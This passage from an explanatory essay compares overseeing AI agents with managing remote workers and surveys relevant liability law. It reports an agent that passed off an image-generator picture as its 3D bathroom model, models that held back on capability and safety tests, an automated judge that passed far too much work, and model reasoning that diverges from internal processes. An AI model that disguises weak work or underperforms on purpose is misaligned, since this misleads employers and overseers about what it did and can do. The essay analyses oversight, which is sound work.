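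Having a person approve every action is no substitute for these standards. If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and each request takes ten seconds to read, one agent's requests take 50 minutes a day to review, and ten agents' requests take more than eight hours. NIST warns that reviewers in this situation start clicking "allow" without reading. Tomašev and colleagues would approve routine, reversible actions automatically and ask a person only about actions that are risky or impossible to undo, such as deleting a database.

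### Work that only looks finished

Limiting an AI agent's authority doesn't prevent bad work within those limits. On the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 covered for its crude 3D model of a bathroom with a picture from an image generator, which is a kind of substitution by the agent itself. The Center for AI Safety calls the picture faked, although the files don't show whether the agent had anything like an intention to deceive.

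In the center's ring design example, Fable 5 modelled the ring much better than earlier systems but gave it crude, rounded prongs. A jeweller who opened the file would see this ordinary shortcoming at once, and nothing else in the delivery hid it. The bathroom picture was worse because it gave the client a reason not to look at the model.

Using a second AI to check the first helped agents improve their drafts, but it is less safe as a final check. The center had adjusted its automated judge on projects by four older systems until its pass rate was about the same as that of human evaluators, around 3%. The same judge then passed far too many projects by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, although it still ranked the models in roughly the right order. An employer that tunes a checker on last year's agents could therefore trust this year's agents too much, just as their mistakes become harder to see.

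An agent can also do less than it is capable of. In some of the experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite, models held back on capability or safety tests although they could do more elsewhere. These experiments took place in controlled settings rather than ordinary jobs, but an employer who sees only weak work can't tell whether an agent is unable to do better or is holding back.

One way to test an agent is to give it an equivalent task under a different description and compare the results. An employer can hardly do this with a person, who would remember the first task and wonder about the second.

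An employer that finds bad work also has to know which agent did it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* notes that an ID makes it possible to act against the particular agent causing harm. If 200 agents share one account, the employer can't stop one without stopping them all.

### Where the comparison with remote workers holds

As with a remote worker, an employer can't directly see what an AI agent is able to do or watch everything it does. Tomašev and colleagues start from the same economics, but they say that most current agents arguably have no hidden aims of their own and that badly specified goals are the more common problem. The FBI's "identity in depth" also suits agents well, since an ID, narrow access and continued monitoring each cover some of the others' failures.

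The comparison between workers and agents is much weaker on incentives. A worker who cheats risks losing a salary and a good name, and perhaps going to prison, while an agent has no wage to lose, can't be sued, and doesn't need a reference. Tomašev and colleagues propose public reputation records and deposits that an agent forfeits if its work fails. These could be useful, but the deposit is the operator's money, so the operator is the one with a reason to be careful. An operator with a bad record can also start again under new IDs, as a freelancer with bad ratings can, and an agent could build a good record by accepting only easy jobs.

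If one of ten bookkeepers misreads a type of invoice, the other nine probably read it correctly, but ten copies of one AI agent may all misread it. Having one copy check another therefore adds less than a second person would. Dismissing the copy that made the error achieves nothing if the other nine stay, but a correction can reach all ten at once.

An employer can record everything an agent does on company systems, though such monitoring would be intolerable for a person. The case against photographing workers every three minutes doesn't apply to software. Some privacy problems remain, because the log also contains employees' requests to the agent and details of the customers it deals with. South notes that the records that make agents accountable could also be combined into detailed profiles of their users.

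Even a complete log shows actions better than reasons. Asking employees why they chose a method is a fairly good test of whether they understand the work. An agent will nearly always give a fluent answer to the same question, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match its internal process. It is usually better to have the agent repeat the task with one detail changed and see whether the result changes as it should.

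### What the law asks of firms that use agents

As of December 2026, the law mostly treats an AI agent as something a firm uses, so the firm is responsible for what it does. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ruled on a claim by Jake Moffatt, a passenger whom Air Canada's website chatbot had misinformed about refunds for bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, but few firms would want to try the argument again.

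California has barred a similar defence since January 2026, when a state law known as AB 316 stopped defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that the AI did not cause the harm. Under long-standing laws in nearly every American state, automated systems can also make binding contracts that no person has reviewed. In the example, a $150 purchase of the wrong program would therefore probably bind the company, and its internal records would help it work out which instruction had gone wrong.

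The EU's AI Act is more specific. People must generally be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. High-risk systems, which include many of those used to hire and manage workers, must have effective human oversight, and firms that use them must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An office agent that books travel would not normally count as high-risk. The EU is phasing these rules in. EU countries also have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules that treat software as a product, which could make it easier for injured people to claim compensation from an agent's maker.

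The United States has no federal law comparable to the AI Act, and no general rule in American or EU law yet requires a firm to give each agent its own identity. Still, a firm accused of carelessness could defend itself much better with a record like the one for the $600 purchase, which would show who set the limit and that it worked.
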